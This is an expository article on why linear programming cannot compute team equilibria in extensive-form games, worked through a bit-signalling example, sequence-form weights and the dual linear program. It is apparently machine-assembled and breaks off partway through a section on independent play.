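# Why linear programming fails to compute team equilibria in extensive-form games

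## What a team equilibrium is and what has to be computed

An extensive-form game is represented as a tree of moves, with payoffs at the leaves. In an extensive-form team game, two sides have opposite payoffs, and at least one side consists of several players who share every win and loss but do not all have the same information. Examples include partners at contract bridge and colluding poker players who cannot talk privately during play. A team equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, such that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

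An equilibrium is easy to compute for two individual players who never forget anything. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, and a linear program about as large as the tree also computes an equilibrium. Koller and Megiddo also proved that the task is NP-hard for a player who forgets. Linear programming fails for teams because a team behaves like a player who forgets, even when every member has a perfect memory.

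### Game trees and strategies

Play starts at the root of the tree and follows one edge at a time until it reaches a leaf. At each node that isn't a leaf, either a player picks an action or chance picks one with fixed probabilities that everybody knows. In a zero-sum game, one side's payoff is always minus the other's, so one number per leaf is enough to specify both.

Players rarely see everything that has happened. Game theorists represent this with information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. The player must therefore act the same way at every node in the set. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, uses the example of Kuhn poker, in which two players each receive one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King. A first player who holds the Queen does not know whether the other holds the King or the Jack, so the two corresponding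 nodes form one information set.

A pure strategy is a complete plan for the game that fixes one action at every information set. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, from which the player draws once, before play begins. A behavioural strategy is an independent lottery at each information set. Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behavioural strategies are interchangeable for a player with perfect recall (defined below), but they are not interchangeable for a team.

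The usual way to rate a strategy in a zero-sum game is to assume that the opponent knows the strategy, but not the outcomes of its randomization, and replies as harmfully as possible. A max-min strategy does best under this assumption. If both sides may use mixed strategies, then by the minimax theorem the highest expected payoff that one side can guarantee itself equals the lowest to which the other side can hold it. This payoff is the value of the game.

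### Linear programs, polynomial time and NP-hardness

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The standard form in von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* is to maximise c⊤y subject to Ay ≤ b and y ≥ 0, where y is the list of unknowns and A, b and c are given. If the constraints confine y to a bounded region, that region is a polytope, a convex body with flat sides, and at least one of its corners is optimal. Known algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time.

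An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Here the input is the whole game tree, with its payoffs and chance probabilities. A pure strategy picks an action at every information set, so a player can have far more pure strategies than the tree has nodes. A player with thirty information sets and two actions at each has more than a billion. A method that starts by listing all the pure strategies therefore does not run in polynomial time.

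NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. For a game, the yes-or-no question is whether a player or team can guarantee at least a given payoff.

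### The bit-signalling game

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game, easy to check by hand, in which two teammates face one opponent.

1. Chance draws a bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability.
2. Teammate 1 sees the bit and publicly announces a bit, which may be the true one or the false one.
3. Teammate 2, who knows only the announcement, guesses the drawn bit.
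4. The opponent, who also knows only the announcement, guesses the drawn bit without learning teammate 2's guess.

The team gets +1 if teammate 2 guesses right and the opponent guesses wrong, and −1 otherwise. The tree has sixteen leaves, one for each combination of bit, announcement and two guesses, and the team wins at four of them. Each player has two information sets. Teammate 1's are A0 and A1, named after the bit drawn, and teammate 2's are B0 and B1, named after the bit announced.

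Teammate 1 must publicly communicate the bit to teammate 2 without revealing it to the opponent. No pure strategy achieves this. An opponent who knows the team's plan can infer teammate 2's guess from the announcement and make the same guess, which gives the team −1 every time.

The teammates do better if they toss a coin together before the game and keep the result to themselves. On heads, teammate 1 announces the true bit and teammate 2 repeats it. On tails, teammate 1 announces the false bit and teammate 2 guesses the opposite. Teammate 2 is now always right. The announcement gives the opponent no information, because to the opponent it is as likely to be false as true, so the opponent is wrong half the time. The team's expected payoff is 0.

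The team cannot do better, because an opponent who ignores the announcement and guesses by tossing a coin is wrong half the time whatever the team does. The team therefore wins at most half the time against this opponent, and the value of the game with correlated play is exactly 0.

### Team correlated equilibrium

In correlated play, teammates draw a joint pure plan before the game, using randomness that the other side cannot observe. Each then follows their own part of the plan. During play, they can pass information to each other only through moves in the game.

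A team's strategy is easier to compute with as a list of numbers, one per leaf. For a leaf z, let x(z) be the probability that the team's plan contains every action the team must take on the way to z. For a pure plan, each x(z) is 0 or 1. The plan "announce the truth and repeat it", for instance, has a 1 at the four leaves where the announcement and teammate 2's guess both equal the drawn bit. The coin-toss strategy has 1/2 at those four leaves and at the four where the announcement is false and teammate 2's guess is right. These numbers need not add up to 1, since they leave out the probabilities of chance outcomes and the opponent's actions.

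The set X of all lists that a team can produce in this way is its strategy polytope. Its corners are the pure plans, and every other point in it is a weighted average of them. If Y is the other side's polytope and p(z) is the probability that chance makes all its moves on the path to z, the team's expected payoff is

u(x, y) = Σ u(z) p(z) x(z) y(z), with the sum running over all leaves z.

This function is linear in x when y is fixed, and linear in y when x is fixed. A team with no opponent therefore maximises a linear function over a polytope, so some corner is optimal and the team doesn't need to randomise. Similarly, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that a single forgetful player always has an optimal pure strategy as long as they never meet the same information set twice in one play.

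Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions*, define a team correlated equilibrium as a pair (x\*, y\*) in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. In symbols,

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y) for every x in X and every y in Y.

Such a pair is a saddle point of u, so x\* maximises, over x in X, the minimum of u(x, y) over y in Y. This concept is also called TMECor, short for "team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation device". *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) introduced it for a team facing a single adversary. The correlation device is an imagined mediator who gives each teammate a plan before play.

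At least one equilibrium always exists, because X and Y are convex and closed and the minimax theorem applies. There may be many equilibria, but they all have the same value, so a team game has a single value to compute. If (x\*, y\*) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y′), because y\* is the most harmful reply to x\*, and u(x\*, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′), because x′ is the team's best reply to y′. The first equilibrium is therefore worth no more to the team than the second. Swapping their roles gives the reverse inequality, so the two values are equal.

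An ordinary Nash equilibrium treats all the players as individuals and requires only that nobody gains by deviating alone. Carminati and colleagues point out that two teammates may be stuck in such an equilibrium although both would profit from switching together. In the bit-signalling game, for example, suppose teammate 1 always announces 0, and teammate 2 and the opponent each guess by tossing a private coin. The team wins a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of −1/2. No single player can improve on this, because the announcement carries no information and nobody acts on it. But if teammate 1 told the truth and teammate 2 repeated it, the team would get 0 against the same coin-tossing opponent. A sensible notion of equilibrium for teams has to allow for such joint deviations, and the natural way to do that is to treat the team as one player.

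### Merging the teammates into one player

Perfect recall is a condition on the tree, defined in terms of sequences. A player's sequence at a node h, written σ(h), is the ordered list of that player's own information sets and actions on the path from the root to h, excluding the information set that contains h. The player has perfect recall if σ(h) = σ(h′) whenever h and h′ lie in the same information set. If the sequences differed, a player who remembered them could tell the nodes apart, so the nodes would not belong in the same information set.

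Perfect recall is a weaker condition than perfect information. The opponent in the bit-signalling game has never known the drawn bit, so they have not forgotten it. They move only once in any play, so their sequence is empty at every node where they act, and they have perfect recall. Both teammates have perfect recall for the same reason.

In the coordinator's game, a single coordinator makes all the team's decisions. Carminati and colleagues build this game by removing the labels that show which teammate owns which information set. The tree, the chance moves and the team's total payoffs stay the same. In the bit-signalling game, the coordinator owns the information sets A0, A1, B0 and B1. The sequences at teammate 2's information sets are as follows.

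| Node | Information set | Teammate 2's sequence | Coordinator's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0, announcement 0 | B0 | empty | (A0, announce 0) |
| Bit 1, announcement 0 | B0 | empty | (A1, announce 0) |
| Bit 0, announcement 1 | B1 | empty | (A0, announce 1) |
| Bit 1, announcement 1 | B1 | empty | (A1, announce 1) |

Teammate 2 passes the test at both information sets, but the coordinator fails it at both. The coordinator knew the drawn bit at A0 or A1 and has to guess it one move later, at B0 or B1. Neither teammate has forgotten anything. Teammate 1 still knows the bit, but teammate 2 now has to act, and the rules give teammate 2 no private way to ask.

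In this game the coordinator forgets an observation, which *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls "signal loss". A coordinator can also forget an action. In *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) give the example of two teammates who pick heads or tails without seeing each other's choice and win if they match. The coordinator makes the first choice and then has to make the second without remembering the first. How hard a team game is to solve depends a good deal on which kind of forgetting occurs.

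Merging the teammates into one coordinator gives them no extra powers. A pure strategy of the coordinator is a pure plan for each teammate. A mixed strategy is a lottery over these joint plans, which the teammates can carry out by drawing one plan together beforehand and then each playing their own part. A behavioural strategy corresponds to teammates who randomise independently. The team correlated equilibria of the original game are therefore exactly the mixed-strategy Nash equilibria of the game between coordinators.

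### Reading a forgetful player as a team

The translation also works in the other direction. A single player who forgets can be turned into a team by assigning each of their information sets to a different agent and sharing the player's payoff equally among the agents. Each agent acts at most once in any play, so their sequence of own earlier actions is empty whenever they act, and they have perfect recall. Recombining the agents under a coordinator gives back the original player. Li and colleagues trace this reading to Isbell's 1957 work.

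Splitting the coordinator into one agent per information set is often unnecessary. *Team Belief DAG* (Zhang, Farina and Sandholm, 2022) allows any division in which each agent has perfect recall over its own information sets. The coordinator of the bit-signalling game could be split into four agents, or into the two teammates of the original rules, and the strategy polytope would be the same.

Absentmindedness is one kind of forgetting that cannot be removed by dividing a player into team members. A player is absentminded if a single path through the tree can cross the same information set twice, as with a driver who passes several identical exits and cannot tell whether they have already passed one. Any team member who takes over that information set has the same problem, because their sequence is empty at the first node and not at the second. The equivalence between teams and forgetful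 players therefore does not cover absentmindedness. Carminati and colleagues exclude it by assuming that all nodes in an information set lie at the same depth of the tree.

The equivalence is mathematically exact, but mixed strategies are more plausible for a team than for a single player with imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a footballer who picks a side before the referee's whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. The shot succeeds only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. With a mixed strategy, the shooter could choose left both times with probability 1/2 and right both times otherwise. The paper sets such strategies aside, arguing that a person who can carry out this lottery has a form of memory. This objection is much weaker for two teammates, who can agree on a side before the game and then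 each need to remember only their own instruction.

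## Writing the linear program for two players who forget nothing

Suppose one person plays both team roles in the bit-signalling game. This person, the announcer, sees the drawn bit, publicly announces a bit, and then guesses the drawn bit, which they still remember. The opponent's task and the payoffs of +1 and −1 are unchanged. Both sides now have perfect recall, and a linear program about as large as the tree solves the game.

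The announcer has six information sets. At A0 and A1 they know the drawn bit. At B00, B01, B10 and B11 they know the drawn bit (the first digit) and their own announcement (the second digit). The opponent has two information sets, C0 and C1, named after the announcement.

### The older method: a matrix of pure strategies

The traditional way to solve such a game is to convert the tree into a matrix, with one row for each pure strategy of one player and one column for each pure strategy of the other. Each entry is the expected payoff to the row player when those two plans meet, averaged over the chance moves. If a(i, j) is the entry in row i and column j, and the row player uses row i with probability p(i), the best guaranteed payoff is the solution of a linear program:

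maximise v subject to Σ p(i) a(i, j) ≥ v for every column j, Σ p(i) = 1, and p(i) ≥ 0, with both sums running over the rows.

This program is correct for any two-player zero-sum game, but it can be very large. The announcer has two actions at each of six information sets, so the matrix has 2⁶ = 64 rows. Many are duplicates. A plan that announces 0 at A0 never reaches B01, so its guess there makes no difference. For each drawn bit, only the announcement and the guess that follows it matter, which leaves 4 options per bit and 4 × 4 = 16 distinct rows.

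The matrix can still grow exponentially after duplicates are removed. In an example from von Stengel's slides, the opponent picks one of ℓ moves, and the player sees the move and goes left or right. The tree has 3ℓ + 1 nodes, and the player has 2^ℓ pure strategies. None of these is redundant, because all ℓ information sets remain reachable whatever the player does. With ℓ = 100, a tree of 301 nodes produces a matrix with more than 10³⁰ rows.

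That game is easy to solve without a matrix, because each of the player's decisions is a separate small problem. Von Stengel's slides therefore include a second family of trees, which have no parts that can be solved separately. In a tree of this family with n nodes, each player still has about 2^√(n/2) strategies after all duplicates are removed.

Even a toy card game produces a fairly large matrix. In Kuhn poker, the first player bets or checks. The second player may call or fold after a bet, and may check or bet after a check. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. For each of the three possible cards, the first player has three plans: bet, check and then fold, or check and then call. The second player has four plans per card, since they need one response to a bet and another to a check. The matrix therefore has 3³ = 27 rows and 4³ = 64 columns, the size given in MIT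 lecture slides.

### Why action probabilities are not enough

A behavioural strategy takes far fewer numbers than a lottery over whole plans, because it has only one probability per action. The announcer needs twelve numbers, two at each information set.

The payoff is no longer linear. If the drawn bit is 0, the probability that the announcer announces 0 and then guesses 0 is the product of two unknowns, one chosen at A0 and the other at B00. In a longer game, a player's contribution to the probability of a leaf may be a product of many unknowns, and a linear program cannot contain such products.

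The sequence form avoids this by using the products as the unknowns. It has one unknown for "announce 0 after seeing 0", and another for "announce 0 after seeing 0, then guess 0". The action probabilities do not appear in the program, but can be recovered afterwards by division.

### One weight per sequence

A player's sequences are the possible lists of their own information sets and actions. Under perfect recall, the last information set and action determine the rest of the list, so a player has one sequence for each action at each information set, plus the empty sequence. The announcer has 6 × 2 + 1 = 13 sequences and the opponent has 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A player never has more sequences than the tree has nodes.

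The weight of a sequence is the probability that the player's strategy prescribes every action in it. Let x∅ be the weight of the announcer's empty sequence. Digits in a subscript give the drawn bit, the announcement and the guess, in that order. So x₀₁ is the weight of announcing 1 after seeing bit 0, and x₀₁₀ is the weight of that sequence followed by a guess of 0.

The weights have to satisfy three conditions:

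1. No weight is negative.
2. The empty sequence has weight 1.
3. At every information set, the weights of the player's possible continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there.

For the announcer, these conditions give the following seven equations.

| Information set | Sequence leading there | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| (start of the game) | none | x∅ = 1 |
| A0 | empty | x₀₀ + x₀₁ = x∅ |
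| A1 | empty | x₁₀ + x₁₁ = x∅ |
| B00 | (A0, announce 0) | x₀₀₀ + x₀₀₁ = x₀₀ |
| B01 | (A0, announce 1) | x₀₁₀ + x₀₁₁ = x₀₁ |
| B10 | (A1, announce 0) | x₁₀₀ + x₁₀₁ = x₁₀ |
| B11 | (A1, announce 1) | x₁₁₀ + x₁₁₁ = x₁₁ |

Sequence weights, like the leaf weights x(z), leave out the probabilities of chance moves. The weights at A0 therefore add up to 1, and so do the weights at A1, even though chance leads to each set only half the time.

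These equations require perfect recall. The right-hand side of each equation is the weight of the single sequence σ(h) that all nodes in the information set share. If nodes in the same set had different sequences, the right-hand side would not be uniquely defined.

In matrix notation, the equations are Ex = e. The matrix E has one row for the start of the game and one for each information set, and its entries are all 0, 1 or −1. The list e has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The opponent's weights y satisfy a similar system, Fy = f. Here the opponent's sequences are the empty one and the four combinations of an announcement and a guess, so the system is

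y∅ = 1, y₀₀ + y₀₁ = y∅, y₁₀ + y₁₁ = y∅,

where y₀₁ is the weight of hearing announcement 0 and guessing 1.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the game. Suppose chance draws one of k values instead of a bit, the announcement is still a single bit, and both guesses range over the k values. The announcer has 2k² + 2k + 1 sequences but (2k)^k distinct pure strategies. For k = 2, these are the 13 sequences and 16 strategies above. For k = 10, there are 221 sequences and more than ten trillion strategies.

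### From weights back to a strategy

It remains to check that the equations describe the player's strategies exactly, with nothing missing and nothing extra.

Every mixed strategy satisfies these equations. A pure strategy gives weight 1 to the sequences it follows and weight 0 to all others. If it follows the sequence leading to an information set, it picks exactly one action there, so exactly one continuation has weight 1. Otherwise, all the continuations have weight 0. The equation holds in both cases. A mixed strategy's weights are averages of pure strategies' weights, and averages of solutions to linear equations are also solutions.

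Conversely, any nonnegative solution comes from a strategy that the player can carry out. At information set h, the player should choose action a with probability

b(a) = x(σ(h)a) / x(σ(h)),

where σ(h)a is the sequence σ(h) followed by action a. The announcer at B00, for instance, guesses 0 with probability x₀₀₀ / x₀₀. The equation at B00 ensures that the two guessing probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a sequence gives back its weight, because the intermediate terms cancel: (x₀₀ / x∅) × (x₀₀₀ / x₀₀) = x₀₀₀.

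This division also depends on perfect recall. The player must choose each action with the same probability at every node of the information set. With a single parent sequence, there is only one denominator, so the division gives one probability for each action.

If the denominator is zero, the ratio is 0/0 and the weights don't determine the player's behaviour at that information set. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, point out that any behaviour there will do if the aim is only to find an equilibrium. The player's own earlier choices prevent play from reaching that information set.

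### Kuhn's theorem

The two halves of this argument prove Kuhn's theorem. A player can turn a mixed strategy into an equivalent behavioural one by computing the weight it gives each sequence, then dividing that weight by the weight of the sequence it extends. The behavioural strategy has the same weight on every sequence, so it reaches every leaf with the same probability whatever the opponent does. Conversely, a player can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all the independent draws before the game starts.

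In the announcer's game, the theorem allows a player to ignore correlation between the choices at A0 and A1, which has no effect on the outcome because no play passes through both. Suppose a lottery picks "always announce 0" or "always announce 1" with equal probability, combined with a correct guess in either case. The planned announcements at A0 and A1 then always match. If the lottery is instead between always announcing the true bit and always announcing the false one, again with equal probability and a correct guess, the planned announcements always differ. Both lotteries give weight 1/2 to every announcement, as does an announcer who tosses a fresh coin on reaching A0 or A1.

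A mixed strategy over all 64 pure strategies has 63 free parameters. The announcer's weights have only 6, because the thirteen unknowns must satisfy seven equations. By Kuhn's theorem, the parameters left out have no effect on the payoff. A program that optimises over behavioural strategies therefore finds one whose guaranteed payoff is as high as any mixed strategy's.

Foo and Schipper (2025) state the theorem and its converse as an equivalence: a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each node with the same probability. Perfect recall is therefore necessary for the theorem to hold.

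### The payoff as a matrix product

Each leaf z lies at the end of one sequence for each player. The leaf weight x(z) is the weight of the player's sequence at z, and y(z) is the weight of the opponent's. Each term of the expected payoff Σ u(z) p(z) x(z) y(z) therefore contains only one unknown from each player. In an example from another set of MIT slides, play reaches one leaf with probability 1/6 × 0.08 × 0.4, the product of the chance probability and the two players' sequence weights.

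To write the sum compactly, let A be a matrix with one row for each of the player's sequences and one column for each of the opponent's. Its entry for a pair of sequences is the sum of p(z)u(z) over the leaves where those two sequences end, or zero if there are none. The expected payoff is then x⊤Ay, where ⊤ marks a transpose.

The matrix for the announcer's game has 13 rows and 5 columns, but only 16 of its 65 entries are nonzero, one for each leaf. The four leaves where the announcer wins have entry +1/2, and the other twelve have −1/2, because chance draws each bit with probability 1/2. In general, the matrix has at most as many nonzero entries as the tree has leaves, so a computer can store it in space proportional to the size of the tree.

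### Turning the max-min problem into one linear program

The player wants the strategy with the best guarantee:

maximise over x the minimum over y of x⊤Ay, subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0, Fy = f, y ≥ 0.

This is not yet a linear program, because it has a minimisation nested inside a maximisation and the payoff multiplies the unknowns x by the unknowns y. Linear programming duality solves both problems.

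Fix the player's weights x for a moment. The numbers in A⊤x are then constants, one for each of the opponent's sequences, and the opponent faces an ordinary linear program:

minimise (A⊤x)⊤y subject to Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solutions set bounds on the first. The dual of the opponent's problem has one unknown for each equation in Fy = f:

maximise f⊤q subject to F⊤q ≤ A⊤x.

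The unknowns q may be negative. To see why they give a bound, take any q that satisfies the constraint and any strategy y of the opponent. Then

f⊤q = (Fy)⊤q = y⊤(F⊤q) ≤ y⊤(A⊤x) = x⊤Ay.

The inequality holds because no entry of y is negative. The opponent therefore cannot push the player's payoff below f⊤q for any permitted q. By strong duality, the highest of these lower bounds equals the lowest payoff the opponent can force.

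The inner minimisation can now give way to a maximisation over q. The player was already maximising over x, so the two maximisations merge into one. If x is an unknown again, the constraint F⊤q ≤ A⊤x is still linear, because x and q appear on different sides and never multiply each other. The final program is:

**maximise f⊤q subject to Ex = e, F⊤q ≤ A⊤x, x ≥ 0.**

Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, derive a more general program that reduces to this one when its extra parameter is zero. Von Stengel derives the opponent's program, which minimises e⊤u subject to E⊤u ≥ Ay, Fy = f and y ≥ 0. The two programs are duals, and their shared optimal value is the value of the game. An optimal x and an optimal y together form an equilibrium.

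The unknowns in q have a natural interpretation. There is one for the start of the game, q∅, and one for each of the opponent's information sets. Suppose τ is an opponent sequence that ends with an action at information set h. Its constraint is

q(h) ≤ (A⊤x)(τ) + Σ q(k), with the sum running over the opponent's information sets k that come directly after τ.

The term (A⊤x)(τ) covers the leaves at which the opponent's sequence is τ, and the sum covers everything that happens if the opponent moves again. Because the constraint applies to every action at h, q(h) is at most the result of the action that is worst for the player. The largest possible q(h) is the lowest total the opponent can achieve from h onwards, with each leaf weighted by chance and the player's strategy. The inequalities thus reproduce the usual calculation of a best reply, which works backwards from the leaves to the root.

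The opponent needs perfect recall for this too. Otherwise Fy = f would not describe the opponent's strategies correctly, and the dual would bound the wrong problem.

The program has one variable for each of the player's sequences, one for each of the opponent's information sets, and one for q∅. Besides x ≥ 0, its constraints are the equation x∅ = 1, one constraint for each of the player's information sets, and one for each of the opponent's sequences. The number of variables and constraints grows at most linearly with the size of the tree, so known algorithms solve the program in time polynomial in that size.

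### Solving the announcer's game

The announcer's program has 16 unknowns: the 13 weights, q∅, and q₀ and q₁, which belong to the opponent's information sets C0 and C1. Its constraints are the seven equations in the table, the condition that no weight is negative, and one inequality for each of the opponent's five sequences. The program maximises q∅.

| Opponent's sequence | Inequality |
|---|---|
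| empty | q∅ ≤ q₀ + q₁ |
| hear 0, guess 0 | q₀ ≤ ½ (x₁₀₁ − x₁₀₀ − x₀₀₀ − x₀₀₁) |
| hear 0, guess 1 | q₀ ≤ ½ (x₀₀₀ − x₀₀₁ − x₁₀₀ − x₁₀₁) |
| hear 1, guess 0 | q₁ ≤ ½ (x₁₁₁ − x₁₁₀ − x₀₁₀ − x₀₁₁) |
| hear 1, guess 1 | q₁ ≤ ½ (x₀₁₀ − x₀₁₁ − x₁₁₀ − x₁₁₁) |

In the second row, for example, the opponent hears 0 and guesses 0. The announcer then wins only by guessing 1 when the bit is 1, so the weight x₁₀₁ has a plus sign and the other three weights with announcement 0 have minus signs.

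One optimal solution is to announce 0 every time and then guess the remembered bit. Its nonzero weights are

x∅ = x₀₀ = x₁₀ = x₀₀₀ = x₁₀₁ = 1.

All seven equations hold. Both upper limits on q₀ are ½ (1 − 1) = 0, and both upper limits on q₁ are 0 because the announcer never announces 1, so the largest possible q∅ is 0.

No other weights can do better. Adding the two inequalities for q₀ and dividing by two gives

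q₀ ≤ −½ (x₀₀₁ + x₁₀₀) ≤ 0.

The terms in the bracket are the weights of the announcer's wrong guesses after announcing 0. Similarly, q₁ ≤ −½ (x₀₁₁ + x₁₁₀) ≤ 0. So q∅ ≤ 0 for every strategy, and the value of the game is exactly 0. Weighting the two inequalities equally corresponds to the opponent's optimal strategy of guessing by coin toss, y₀₀ = y₀₁ = y₁₀ = y₁₁ = 1/2.

The program also values a bad strategy correctly. If the announcer always tells the truth and then guesses right, the nonzero weights are x∅ = x₀₀ = x₁₁ = x₀₀₀ = x₁₁₁ = 1. The inequality for "hear 0, guess 0" becomes q₀ ≤ −½, and the one for "hear 1, guess 1" becomes q₁ ≤ −½. The guarantee falls to −1 because the opponent can repeat the announcement.

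The value is the same as for the two teammates, but the announcer doesn't need their secret coin. The announcer already knows the bit when guessing, so the announcement can be uninformative.

### How researchers arrived at the program

Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper introduced perfect recall, the modern form of information sets, and the theorem about behavioural strategies. Romanovsky's *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962) introduced the sequence form, reducing a perfect-recall game to a matrix game with linear constraints on the strategies. The three-page paper appeared in a Soviet journal, and Western researchers overlooked it for decades. Carminati and colleagues describe von Stengel's later work as a rediscovery.

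Romanovsky's reduction could not have led to a polynomial-time result in 1962, because nobody yet had a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan gave one in 1979, using the ellipsoid method, which encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and shrinks it step by step. At each step, the method needs only a way to find one constraint that the current candidate violates, or to establish that there is none, so it can run without a complete list of the constraints.

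Koller and Megiddo's 1992 polynomial algorithm, published in the same paper as their hardness result for forgetful players, relied on this property. It used sequence weights for one player but treated the other player's strategies as whole plans. The resulting program had few unknowns but potentially exponentially many inequalities, one for each of the opponent's pure strategies. To check a candidate x, the algorithm computed the opponent's best reply by working backwards through the tree. If that reply satisfied its inequality, all the other inequalities held too; otherwise, the algorithm had found the violated constraint it needed.

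Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel eliminated the long list of inequalities in 1994 by using sequence weights for both players, which gave the small program derived above. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, presented the sequence form as a general replacement for the matrix of pure strategies. In a companion paper that year, the three extended the method to two players whose payoffs are not opposite. Such a game leads to a linear complementarity program, which also requires that certain pairs of unknowns never both be positive. This program is still about as large as the tree but is harder to solve. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard for such games and for games with more than two players.

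Miltersen and Sørensen report that Billings and colleagues applied the zero-sum program in 2003 to simplified versions of two-player Texas Hold'em with roughly ten million positions each. Gilpin and Sandholm used it in 2005 to solve Rhode Island Hold'em, a smaller poker game. For larger games, researchers often use counterfactual regret minimisation, which runs a separate learning rule at each of a player's decision points and improves the strategy over many rounds. Its standard form also relies on perfect recall.

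Experience with poker also showed that a solution of the program, though it guarantees the value of the game, need not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with a game called Guess-the-Ace. Player I can end the game at once with no payment, or offer Player II $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player II should guess that it isn't. But when Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with the software package Gambit, the resulting strategy had Player II guess the ace of spades every time. This strategy is still part of an equilibrium, because Player I would lose money on average by making the offer and so never makes it.

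Miltersen and Sørensen keep the linear program but require every sequence of k actions to have weight at least ε^k, where ε is a small positive number. Each player must then prepare for every situation the opponent's mistakes could create, and dividing the weights never produces 0/0. As ε shrinks to zero, the solutions approach an equilibrium that also prescribes sensible play after a mistake. In the zero-sum case, the whole computation still takes polynomial time.

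*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) builds further conditions into the same equations by restricting the action probabilities at each information set to a polytope with m! corners for m actions. The paper keeps the program polynomial in size by adding m² unknowns per information set instead of listing the corners. The added equations also use the weight of the single sequence leading to each information set, so they too require perfect recall.

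## Deciding what teammates may share: correlated, independent or communicating play

The announcer needed no secret coin, but two teammates cannot rely on a single shared memory. How well they can do depends on what the rules let them share. The three standard cases are correlated, independent and communicating play.

In correlated play, teammates share randomness before the game but cannot communicate during it. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, describes a team that writes several joint plans, seals each in an envelope and draws one just before play. Once the teammates have agreed on the plans and their probabilities, they don't have to meet for the draw, because each can seed the same random number generator from a common clock and get the same plan.

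In independent play, teammates may agree in advance on the probabilities each will use, but each randomizes separately. The best result they can guarantee is the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME), which von Stengel and Koller introduced in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). Celli and Gatti give the example of security agencies that guard the same site but cannot share information. *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2019) gives a biological example. In a standard model of evolution, a species is a team, its genes are the players, and the variants of different genes occur independently.

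In communicating play, the teammates keep a private channel open throughout the game. Celli and Gatti model the channel as a mediator. Teammates report each information set they reach, and the mediator tells them which action to play. The resulting equilibrium is called TMECom.

Teammates have no reason to lie to a mediator or ignore its advice, because they share every payoff. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (Zhang, 2025) uses the game of chicken to show what can happen when their payoffs differ. Two teammates get 6 each if both back down. If only one backs down, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7, and if neither does, both get 0. A coordinator who maximised the total would tell both to back down, but each could then gain by disobeying.

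### The bit-signalling game with and without a shared coin

Suppose the two teammates randomise independently. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities that teammate 1 announces 0 after seeing bit 0 and bit 1, and let g be the probability that teammate 2 guesses 0 after hearing 0. If the opponent guesses 1 after hearing 0, the team wins through this announcement with probability ½ s₀g. If the opponent guesses 0, the probability is ½ s₁(1 − g). The opponent picks the smaller, and

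½ min(s₀g, s₁(1 − g)) ≤ ½ √(s₀s₁g(1 − g)) ≤ ¼ √(s₀s₁) ≤ ⅛ (s₀ + s₁).

These steps hold because the smaller of two numbers is at most their geometric mean, g(1 − g) is at most ¼, and a geometric mean is at most the ordinary average. By the same argument, announcement 1 contributes at most ⅛ (2 − s₀ − s₁). The team therefore wins with probability at most ¼, so its expected payoff is at most ¼ − ¾ = −½.

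The teammates seemed to be stuck in an equilibrium with an uninformative announcement and a private coin toss. That equilibrium achieves exactly −½, so it is the best they can do without shared randomness. Any announcement that helps teammate 2 helps the opponent just as much.

The secret joint coin raises the expected payoff to 0 by producing four equally likely cases.

| Joint coin | Drawn bit | Announcement | Teammate 2's guess | Probability |
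|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Teammate 2 is right in every row, and each announcement appears once with each bit, so it tells the opponent nothing.

The teammates have to share the coin. If teammate 1 tosses one coin to choose between truth and falsehood, and teammate 2 tosses a separate coin to choose between repeating and inverting, each still behaves as before when viewed alone. But teammate 2 is now right only half the time, so the team's chance of winning falls from ½ to ¼.

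### Why independent play is hard to optimise

Under independent play, each leaf weight is a product of probabilities chosen by different teammates. For example, the leaves with bit 0, announcement 0 and guess 0 have weight s₀g.

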